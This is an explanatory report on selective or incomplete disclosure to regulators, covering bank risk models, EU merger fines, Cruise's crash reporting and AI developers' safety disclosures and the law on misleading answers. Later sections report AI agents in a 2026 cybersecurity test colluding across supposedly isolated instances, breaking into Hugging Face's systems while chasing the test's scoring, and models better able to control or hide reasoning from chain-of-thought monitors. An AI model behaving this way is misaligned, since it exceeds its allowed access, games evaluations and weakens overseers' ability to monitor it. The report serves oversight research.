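Bank regulators have a better way to find such omissions, because they can sometimes compare a bank's answer with what happened next. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses, and riskier assets require more of it. Under the international Basel rules, many large banks estimate the risk with their own models, so a bank that reports less risk can hold less capital.

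A bank reports a value-at-risk for the assets it trades. At the usual 99% level, this is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They counted "exceptions", days when a bank lost more than the figure it had reported.

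The banks' risk figures were least reliable during the financial crisis, when regulators needed them most. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions (days when losses exceed the bank's estimate) in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk the bank takes. Exceptions averaged 0.54 per quarter over the whole period, close to the expected number, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

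Exceptions were also more common when a bank was short of capital and had more to gain from reporting low risk. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between banks and for market-wide shocks.

Banks that were short of capital might also have had models that performed badly in the crisis. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the "green zone", while one with five to nine is in the "yellow zone", where it faces more scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank in the yellow zone has less reason to avoid further exceptions because it has already incurred much of the penalty for getting caught.

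Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply at the threshold. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a fifth exception is itself some evidence of a poor model.

The capital penalty is also fairly weak. A bank's capital requirement is its reported ten-day value-at-risk times a multiplier, which rises from 3 in the green zone to 4 after ten exceptions. Suppose a bank reports only 75% of its true risk. In the green zone, it needs capital of 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 times its true value-at-risk, while an honest bank needs 3 times. After ten exceptions, it needs 0.75 × 4 = 3 times, the same as the honest bank. It still faces the extra scrutiny, but the higher multiplier only ends its saving and doesn't make up for the capital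 it avoided holding earlier.

Smaller understatements are hard to detect. The next table assumes that a bank's daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, and that a year has 250 trading days.

| Risk that the bank reports | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| Its true risk | 2.5 | 89% |
| 10% less | 4.5 | 52% |
| 25% less | 10 | 2% |

A regulator that relied on the green zone would miss about half of the banks that understated their risk by 10%, and would wrongly suspect one in nine honest banks.

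### Asking several banks about the same borrower

A regulator may wait years to learn whether a bank underestimated the risk of default on its loans, because most borrowers repay even when that risk is high. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, instead compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Groups of banks often share a large loan, and US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default. These estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same.

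The 2014 version, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans. For each loan, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of the probability that a loan would default. The typical estimate was 0.7%, and estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in a bank's main capital ratio. A bank that lowers its estimate for an average loan from 1.5% to 0.8% needs about a sixth less capital for that loan.

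One low estimate is weak evidence of bias, because the bank may know something good about the borrower. The median is also a rough benchmark, since on average only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on the same loan. If two banks disagree, the midpoint between them can't show which one is wrong. The bias became visible only across thousands of loans, because the gaps from the median depended on how much capital the bank had, which shouldn't affect whether its borrower can repay.

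Plosser and Santos considered whether banks with little capital were just less cautious. They found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time. The pattern was stronger for loans to private companies, where less public information is available to contradict a bank's estimate. Low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks set rates using information they had left out of their reports.

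Much of the disagreement between banks may still be innocent. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave substantially different risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives. Comparing banks also can't reveal a bias they all share.

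In a 2022 study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German data to compare loans within each bank. Some companies had two loans from the same bank, one under the bank's own model and one under standard rules, where the bank's estimate didn't affect its capital requirement. According to Plosser and Santos's description of an early draft, banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under their own models, yet those loans defaulted more often. Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew about the extra risk.

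The same bank made both loans, so differences in skill or caution between banks can't explain the result. This makes the evidence stronger than a comparison between banks. The defaults also show which estimates were wrong.

### Choosing a convenient method

A bank can report low risk without falsifying anything by choosing among the methods the rules allow. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank used. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk but actually had more of it.

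This closely resembles selective framing by an AI developer that chooses how to measure its model's safety. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, so a regulator would have to notice that the choices nearly always favour the company.

One solution is to give every company the same test. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank capital rules, asked banks to estimate the capital they would need for an identical portfolio. The required capital ratios averaged around 10% but differed by up to four percentage points, according to Money and Banking's *Bank capital requirements*. Since the portfolio was the same, the differences had to come from the banks' models. This showed the regulator which models to look at more closely, though the banks weren't necessarily being dishonest.

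### Three answers to the European Commission

The bank studies show patterns across many reports, but not what a company knew when it gave a particular answer. Three EU merger cases come closer to showing that. Companies planning a large merger must describe their businesses to the European Commission, which can approve the deal, block it or demand changes. It can also fine them for giving incorrect or misleading information.

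The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 over its purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp. In 2019 it fined General Electric (GE) €52 million over its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of wind turbine blades. In 2021 it imposed a €7.5 million fine on Sigma-Aldrich, a supplier of laboratory chemicals that the German company Merck had bought. The next table summarises its findings.

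| | Facebook | GE | Sigma-Aldrich |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission wanted to know | Could Facebook match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts? | Was GE developing a more powerful offshore turbine than its existing 6-megawatt one? | Which research projects were linked to the business that the companies had offered to sell to win approval? |
| What the company answered | It couldn't match them automatically and reliably. | It had no such turbine in development. | It described the business and its research but didn't mention a project called iCap. |
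| What it left out | Automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew this. | GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. | iCap, a packaging project for laboratory chemicals, was closely linked to that business. |
| How the Commission found out | In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. | The Commission got information from a third party. | The Commission learned of the project after it had approved the merger. |

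GE falsely denied having a product that it was already offering to customers. Facebook's answer was also incorrect, although the word "reliably" makes its case less clear. A company can nearly always find some standard of reliability that its technology doesn't meet. A regulator that gets such an answer should ask how often the matching would fail and whether anybody at the company had tried it.

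Sigma-Aldrich's case is the closest to selective framing, because the main problem was what the company left out. A reader who didn't already know about the iCap project would have had no reason to notice it was missing. The omission affected the outcome, since the Commission approved the merger on condition that the companies sold a business, and the sale package didn't include iCap, which was closely linked to that business.

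The Commission's approval of the Facebook merger stood because in 2014 it had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had concluded that it would still approve the merger. An AI regulator could likewise work out whether its decision would change if an answer it can't check were wrong. It could then concentrate its checks on the answers that could affect its decision.

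### How the missing facts came out

The Commission probably could not have exposed any of these companies by rereading their answers more carefully. It needed information from another source. GE wanted customers to know about its larger turbine and told them something different from what it told the Commission, so people outside the company could contradict its answer. Facebook's answer became hard to defend once WhatsApp announced a change that depended on linking accounts.

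A developer's marketing materials, like those the FTC wants from OpenAI and Anthropic, could also contradict its answers. Contradictions would be easier to find in answers about capabilities than in answers about failures, because a developer may advertise that its agent can work unsupervised for a week but won't advertise that the agent deleted a customer's files during a test.

The comparison that exposed the banks would be harder to make with AI developers. Several banks can lend to the same borrower, but usually only one company has tested an unreleased AI model. To get a second assessment, a regulator would have to give outside evaluators access to the same version of the model. It would still need many comparisons, as with the banks, to tell a biased developer from one that had made an honest mistake.

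The three merger cases can't show how common incomplete answers are, because they are only the ones that were discovered. They also overrepresent facts that a company would eventually make public. GE's turbine and Facebook's account matching were useful to the companies only if they eventually offered them to customers. If GE had cancelled the turbine before telling anyone outside the company, its answer would have been just as false when it gave it, but the Commission might never have found out.

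The bank studies are better evidence of how widespread the problem is, since they include banks that no regulator had accused of anything. But they mostly measure an average tendency, so they don't show how many banks skewed their figures or which ones did it on purpose.

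## What have AI developers told regulators and the public, and what did they leave out?

The best-documented case of an AI developer giving regulators an incomplete account involves Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). After regulators accused Cruise of withholding facts about a crash, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, so anyone can compare what employees told each other with what they told officials a few hours later.

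### What Cruise said about the crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Early news reports wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and didn't mention the other driver. To correct this, Cruise showed journalists a 21-second video that ended at about the moment its own car hit the woman. It also told them the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

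The employees who drafted that sentence shortly after midnight didn't know about the dragging. An engineer worked it out from the car's data and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it three hours later. The communications team kept giving journalists the same sentence well into the afternoon. The sentence is defensible if taken literally, because the car did stop before it moved again. But Quinn Emanuel calls it inaccurate, and most readers would have concluded that the car stayed where it was.

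Cruise gave different audiences different amounts of information:

| Audience | What Cruise provided at first | How the rest came out |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | The short video and the "complete stop" sentence | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | A spoken summary and a video that kept cutting out | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, but its crash reports left out the dragging until 3 November |
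| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | A spoken summary and a video of disputed length | The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services | No video | Cruise sent one on 19 October, after a request on 5 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise employees | They had it on 3 October |

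Some of these facts are still in dispute. The California DMV wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who described the meeting to Quinn Emanuel said Cruise had played the full video, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer didn't settle the matter. Cruise employees also said the California Public Utilities Commission had turned down an offer to see the video. A commission official declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never offered to show the official the video. Both statements could be true if Cruise made the offer to someone else.

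Other regulators can learn the most from the meeting with NHTSA, because NHTSA had asked a good question. Its email that morning requested details of how the car moved before and after the impact. Cruise's team expected to discuss this. According to notes from their preparation, a senior company lawyer thought the second movement was the "Biggest issue candidly".

Cruise's team planned to play the full video and then answer questions. But the officials never saw the dragging clearly, so they didn't ask about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up. The officials thanked Cruise and said the video was worth a thousand words. Afterwards, Cruise's team marked the question about the second movement "Not discussed" in its talking points.

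Several people remembered an exchange in which a Cruise employee said, or agreed, that the last thing you would want to do is move a car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, when firefighters had told Cruise to keep the car still. But an official who hadn't seen the dragging could easily have thought he meant that the car never moved.

### Mistake or strategy?

An omission is strategic if the people answering knew the fact, understood that it mattered and chose to leave it out. Outsiders can usually establish only that something is missing. In Cruise's case they can check all three conditions, and whether the omission was strategic depends on the audience.

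Cruise deliberately kept the dragging from the press. Senior leaders knew about it, discussed whether to update the company's statement and decided not to. One employee wrote in a message that they were leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". The head of communications argued that Cruise had no obligation to tell journalists anything.

The evidence on whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging from regulators is more mixed. Its team chose the full video for NHTSA partly because they didn't want to "be accused of hiding the ball", and they sent the agency a copy within three hours of the meeting. People trying to hide the dragging would hardly have done that. But they left officials to spot the dragging, the most important fact, for themselves, and said nothing when they knew the video had failed.

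The written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA's form required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first draft to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging. He sent it for approval to colleagues, including the lawyer who had made the "biggest issue" comment. The draft went through several changes, such as replacing "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

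For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the crash or the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to the woman's condition. The paralegal then reported no updates. So a company can leave out a fact that more than 100 of its employees know because the person filling in the form doesn't know it. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking who prepared an answer and whom they consulted.

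Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. However, Cruise and GM were its clients, and it didn't interview any of the regulators.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that Cruise had admitted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The admission is stronger evidence that the omission was strategic than the omission alone. But it was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence about what individual employees intended.

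### What the omission cost Cruise

Cruise's deal with prosecutors included a $500,000 criminal fine and let them revive the case during the following three years if Cruise broke the terms. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

The California Public Utilities Commission's fine was much smaller. According to the commission's January 2024 ruling, Cruise offered $75,000 to settle, and a judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the commission lacked the full details. The total was $112,500, the most the commission could impose, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay it.

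The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more. The DMV suspended them on 24 October 2023, and large layoffs, a recall and a change of senior management followed. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the DMV also had doubts about the cars' safety.

NHTSA's order also required Cruise to plan for "objective reporting" that describes what the driving system did in each incident. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that needed extra details about the system's role. All four were low-speed crashes without serious injuries, so Cruise had much less reason to hide anything, which suggests that it left out details partly out of habit.

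### Is the tested model the one people use?

Researchers who study developers of large AI models rarely see the developers' internal messages. They mostly compare public documents with a list of what those documents should contain. This works well for finding omissions, but researchers can learn little from it about why developers left things out.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a developer's published safety tests to the model that customers use. After release, a developer can retrain a model, change its standing instructions or adjust its safety filters without changing the product name. For example, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. A system card may therefore accurately describe a model that nobody uses any more.

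The study covered nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 |
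| Has no contract terms that could restrict outside benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's system card for its 2025 model GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". But software developers who pay to use the model choose among dated versions. The card doesn't specify which of these OpenAI tested, so readers can't use it to match the results to a particular version.

Anthropic is the one partial exception in the table. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is also selective, but it may make the released model look more dangerous than it is. A regulator that wanted a cautious estimate could reasonably prefer the highest score, as long as the developer explained how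 it chose the figure.

The contract terms could make outside checks harder. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, though it had the study's highest percentage score for transparency. The other five companies with restrictive terms forbid certain competitive uses, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. These clauses may exist mainly to stop rivals from copying a model.

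Abraham and Bucknall argue that companies could provide the missing link if they wanted to. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each one with a code calculated from its contents, so users can confirm that the model hasn't changed. This would probably be harder for a company whose service combines a model with filters and instructions that change often, and perhaps few customers have asked for it. The missing link is therefore good evidence that companies left information out, but weak evidence that they were trying to mislead.

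One researcher did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. They looked only at public information, so a regulator with legal powers might get the missing information by asking for it. Their main finding is consistent with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader scorecard of major developers. According to the researchers, disclosure about models after release was one of the weakest areas in that index.

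Reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also often have gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, and 75% of the models had safety-specific information. But many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and described no tests.

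A model's developer predicted how much its card covered, but its popularity didn't. Chae and colleagues attribute this to each company's practices and conventions. If so, many of the gaps come from the company's usual way of writing cards, and it may not have decided to hide anything about a particular model. However, they measured coverage by counting keywords, which can't distinguish a careful safety section from a vague one that uses the same words.

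### Can anyone still read the model's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something harmful. This monitoring works only if the text is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about this up to mid-October 2026. They chose five questions, and all three companies got the same grades:

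| Question | Disclosure by each company |
|---|---|
| Can qualified outsiders see the raw reasoning, and enough of the model's design to judge whether it needs that reasoning? | Partial |
| Can people read the reasoning? | Partial |
| Does it reflect how the model actually reached its answer? | Partial |
| How often does harmful behaviour get past the monitor? | Partial |
| How much better does a monitor work if it can read the reasoning? | Full |

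The grades are identical, but the companies' reporting differs. Google DeepMind rates readability on the scale that Davies and Bearman recommend, but its safety reports don't systematically cover whether the reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI report on faithfulness but measure it in different ways. Even with a full set of answers, a regulator would have trouble telling which company's models are easiest to monitor.

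Developers have some good reasons to keep their models' raw reasoning private. Rivals could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that doesn't appear in the final answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

The companies' promises of access leave them so much choice that either could keep its promise and still refuse most requests. Anthropic has said it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's design with outside evaluators if those details are "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

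Partial grades don't show that the companies were avoiding these questions. The first version of the audit came out only in July 2026, so the companies had little time to adopt its list. A partial grade will be stronger evidence of avoidance in a year or two, if a company has seen the list and still leaves out the same results.

### Bad results that developers published

Developers also publish results that make their models look worse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It added that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning and that it was better at controlling what its reasoning revealed. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it considered the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic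 reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to control its reasoning.

Other developers have also published unflattering information. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

These disclosures are evidence that system cards are more than marketing. OpenAI's report drew a lot of criticism, including from a US senator. The simplest disclosure models predict that a company will hide its worst results if it can plausibly claim not to have them.

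OpenAI couldn't easily have made that claim. Since GPT-5.4, it had reported how well monitors work with and without a model's reasoning, so readers would probably have noticed if a later card left the figures out. Outsiders might also have discovered some of the change. OpenAI may simply have been honest, but regulators can learn from the example whatever its motive was. When developers report the same measure for every model, it is harder for them to drop it after a bad result.

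A bad result in a system card also doesn't prove that the card is complete. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a new design that lets it do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Readers therefore know that the model became harder to monitor but not exactly why. OpenAI may be protecting a trade secret, but regulators would want to know whether its next models will have the same problem.

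Developers can also soften bad news through their choice of comparison. Google DeepMind found that, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. That may well be the fairest comparison, but a monitor has to work with reasoning of whatever length the model produces, so a regulator should ask for the unadjusted figures as well.

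### What companies disclosed about the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught this if it had been running. OpenAI was making an embarrassing admission that the monitor was off, but it was also reassuring readers that the monitor works, which they can't check without the agents' logs and the monitor itself.

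METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own findings in August in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior...". It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored.

METR's findings include details that a statement about the monitor leaves out, such as how many agents were involved and what they were trying to achieve. A regulator would need those details to judge whether switching the monitor on is a sufficient remedy. The monitor may also have gaps. According to Davies and Bearman, a later METR exercise found weaknesses in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

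California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards"). The allegation is about how OpenAI ran its tests, so proving it wouldn't show that the company's account of the incident was misleading.

OpenAI has also published a report on another case of misbehaving agents. It printed excerpts from the agents' hard-to-read reasoning next to "plain-language interpretations". This is a good way to present difficult evidence because readers can check each interpretation against the original text, although OpenAI still chose which excerpts to include.

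In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents that covered which monitors would have caught the behaviour. Davies and Bearman cite it when discussing how a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Reviews like this make a company's account more credible, especially if the reviewer can see the underlying records and publish its disagreements.

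Both companies gave the European Commission early briefings, which is evidence that they did not try to keep information from regulators, even though the AI Office reportedly found their documents insufficient.

### Do developers have much reason to mislead?

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports about how they use AI models inside the company. Their main reason is that such reports leave a written record. If a claim turns out to be false or incomplete, regulators can hold the company to what it wrote. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use.

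The argument works best for claims that someone is likely to test. If a developer falsely denies using a model to write its own training code, any engineer who does this work could expose the lie. The argument is weaker when a developer chooses which true facts to report, because the written record then contains no false statements. A regulator would have to find the missing fact elsewhere before the record became useful.

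Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders often can't verify reports on internal use, so a developer could understate the risks. Customers and researchers can at least experiment with a released model, but not with one kept inside the company.

Cruise's case also gives regulators reason to be cautious about relying on written records. The company had to file a description of what happened after the crash, and NHTSA already had a video that would contradict an incomplete one. Cruise still left out the dragging twice. Better incentives might not have prevented the omission if it was careless, and if it was deliberate, even almost certain discovery didn't deter it.

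Fines may do little to deter omissions. If a company expects only one omission in ten to be discovered, fines like Cruise's $2.1 million would cost it about $210,000 per omission on average, which is very little for a large AI developer. Cruise also lost its permits, but American developers don't need a comparable permit to release a model. They may worry more about damage to their reputation than about fines.

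Developers who fear for their reputations could write less informative reports. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to share test results that reveal weak safeguards. They also cite METR's concern that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and share sensitive details privately with regulators or trusted evaluators. Some developers have already given evaluators private access. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Evaluators with this kind of access can run tests that a company has avoided, but so far they have needed the company's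 permission.

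## When is a true but misleading answer unlawful?

Suppose a regulator asks the developer in the running example for the results of its cyber evaluations, and the developer answers, "The model passed three cyber evaluations." This is true, but the developer ran ten evaluations, and the model passed four and failed six. A regulator that mistook the three passes for the full results would be 89% sure the model was well safeguarded. If it saw all ten results, it would be about 2% sure. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on which law applies and often on exactly what the regulator asked.

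### Perjury and the questioner's burden

The best-known American case on true but misleading answers involved Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company couldn't pay its debts. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

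A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The perjury statute covers witnesses who state something they don't believe, and Bronston had only implied something he didn't believe. The Court accepted that he might have meant to mislead. But it thought the lawyer questioning him should have noticed that he hadn't answered the question, and asked again: "The burden is on the questioner to pin the witness down". It also worried that people would be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what their answers implied.

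This reasoning is less convincing when the questioner has no reason to notice a problem. The Court discussed a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says "five times". It doubted that this was even technically true, since the question asked for a number and the person gave the wrong one. "The model passed three cyber evaluations" is somewhere between the two cases. The developer doesn't state how many evaluations it ran, but a busy official could easily overlook the omission.

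The Court also noted that fraud law goes further in punishing people who create a false impression by selecting true statements. Those people choose and arrange what they say, while in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what testimony comes out. A written reply to a regulator shares features of both, because the regulator picks the questions and can send more, but the company has weeks to arrange its answers.

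### False statements to federal agencies

Perjury requires an oath, but a broader American criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, also covers unsworn answers to federal agencies. It prohibits knowingly making a materially false statement or concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

The ban on concealment may not cover selective framing, because an appeals court read it narrowly in the case of David Safavian, a senior official at the agency that manages federal property. In 2002 he went on a golf trip to Scotland with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. He told an ethics officer that his host had no business before the agency, but didn't mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two of the agency's properties.

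In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit threw out the defendant's convictions for concealment. It held that leaving out a fact is a crime only if a specific rule requires the person to disclose it. It also held that answering an official's questions doesn't create a duty to volunteer everything relevant, since Section 1001, the federal false-statements statute, doesn't make people "choose between saying everything and saying nothing".

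Safavian also argued that people in government contracting use "business" to mean an actual contract, which Abramoff never got. The court ruled that the jury should have heard an expert on this usage, because literal truth would have been a complete defence to the false-statement charges. A developer that counted only leaks of customer data as "security incidents" could try the same defence if its engineers really use the term that way. It might still fail, since a second jury convicted Safavian of false statements and obstruction at a retrial.

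A lower court found a duty to disclose in *United States v. Craig* (2019). Gregory Craig's law firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine, and the Justice Department asked about his dealings with the press to decide whether he had to register as a foreign agent. Prosecutors alleged that he left out important facts. The court let the concealment charge go to trial, reasoning that once Craig chose to answer, he had to be "both truthful and complete". It based this duty on a statute and a government form that already required foreign agents to disclose such work, and on the department's focused questions about it.

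Orrick's *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) explains that the appeals court never got to decide whether the ruling was consistent with Safavian's case, because the jury acquitted Craig. But the two cases suggest that omitting a fact is legally riskier for a developer when a law requires it to report that fact and the agency has specifically asked about it. A general invitation such as "Tell us about your testing" probably doesn't create a duty to report a particular fact.

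Obstruction law covers some of the remaining cases. The D.C. Circuit noted that a literally true statement can still mislead, so its truth may not be a complete defence to a charge of obstructing an investigation. But prosecutors would have to prove an improper purpose, which would be hard if the developer's engineers sincerely thought the failed tests were faulty.

The wording of the law also matters a lot. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician who had mentioned borrowing $110,000 when he had borrowed $219,000. According to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court held that a law against false statements in banking matters doesn't cover statements that are misleading but not false. It left open whether Thompson's statement was false. The ABA Journal quotes Chief Justice Roberts as finding it significant that this law "uses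 only the word 'false'". Section 1001, which lists "false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statements, doesn't include "misleading" either.

### Half-truths told to investors

US securities law covers half-truths. Rule 10b-5(b) bans untrue statements, and also bans leaving out important facts if that would make a company's statements misleading to investors.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%.

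The Court held that investors can't sue under this rule over a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, even if another rule required it to speak. They can sue over a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. But the Court didn't explain when a half-truth becomes misleading, as Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* points out.

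Opinions are harder to judge, and developers offer many of them, such as "We believe the model is safe to release." In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyers disagreed.

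By the same logic, a developer that calls its model safe implies that somebody tested it reasonably well. The developer wouldn't have to mention every engineer's doubts, since investors know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence. But a reasonable reader would probably want to know if six of ten tests went badly. *Omnicare* was about documents for selling shares, so a regulator could use its reasoning but couldn't enforce the ruling directly.

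### What the AI laws add

The EU's AI Act bans more than these American laws do. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. Article 101 allows fines if the developer intentionally or negligently supplies information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading". The developer remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it.

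According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine.

The AI Office called its August letters simple requests. In EU merger and competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer, as it did in the merger cases. If the Commission asks by binding decision, the company has to answer, and the Commission can also fine it for an incomplete answer. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't make this distinction. Developers have to answer any request under Article 91, and the ban on incomplete information covers all such requests. It is less clear whether the ban covers documents that a developer volunteers before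 anyone requests them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

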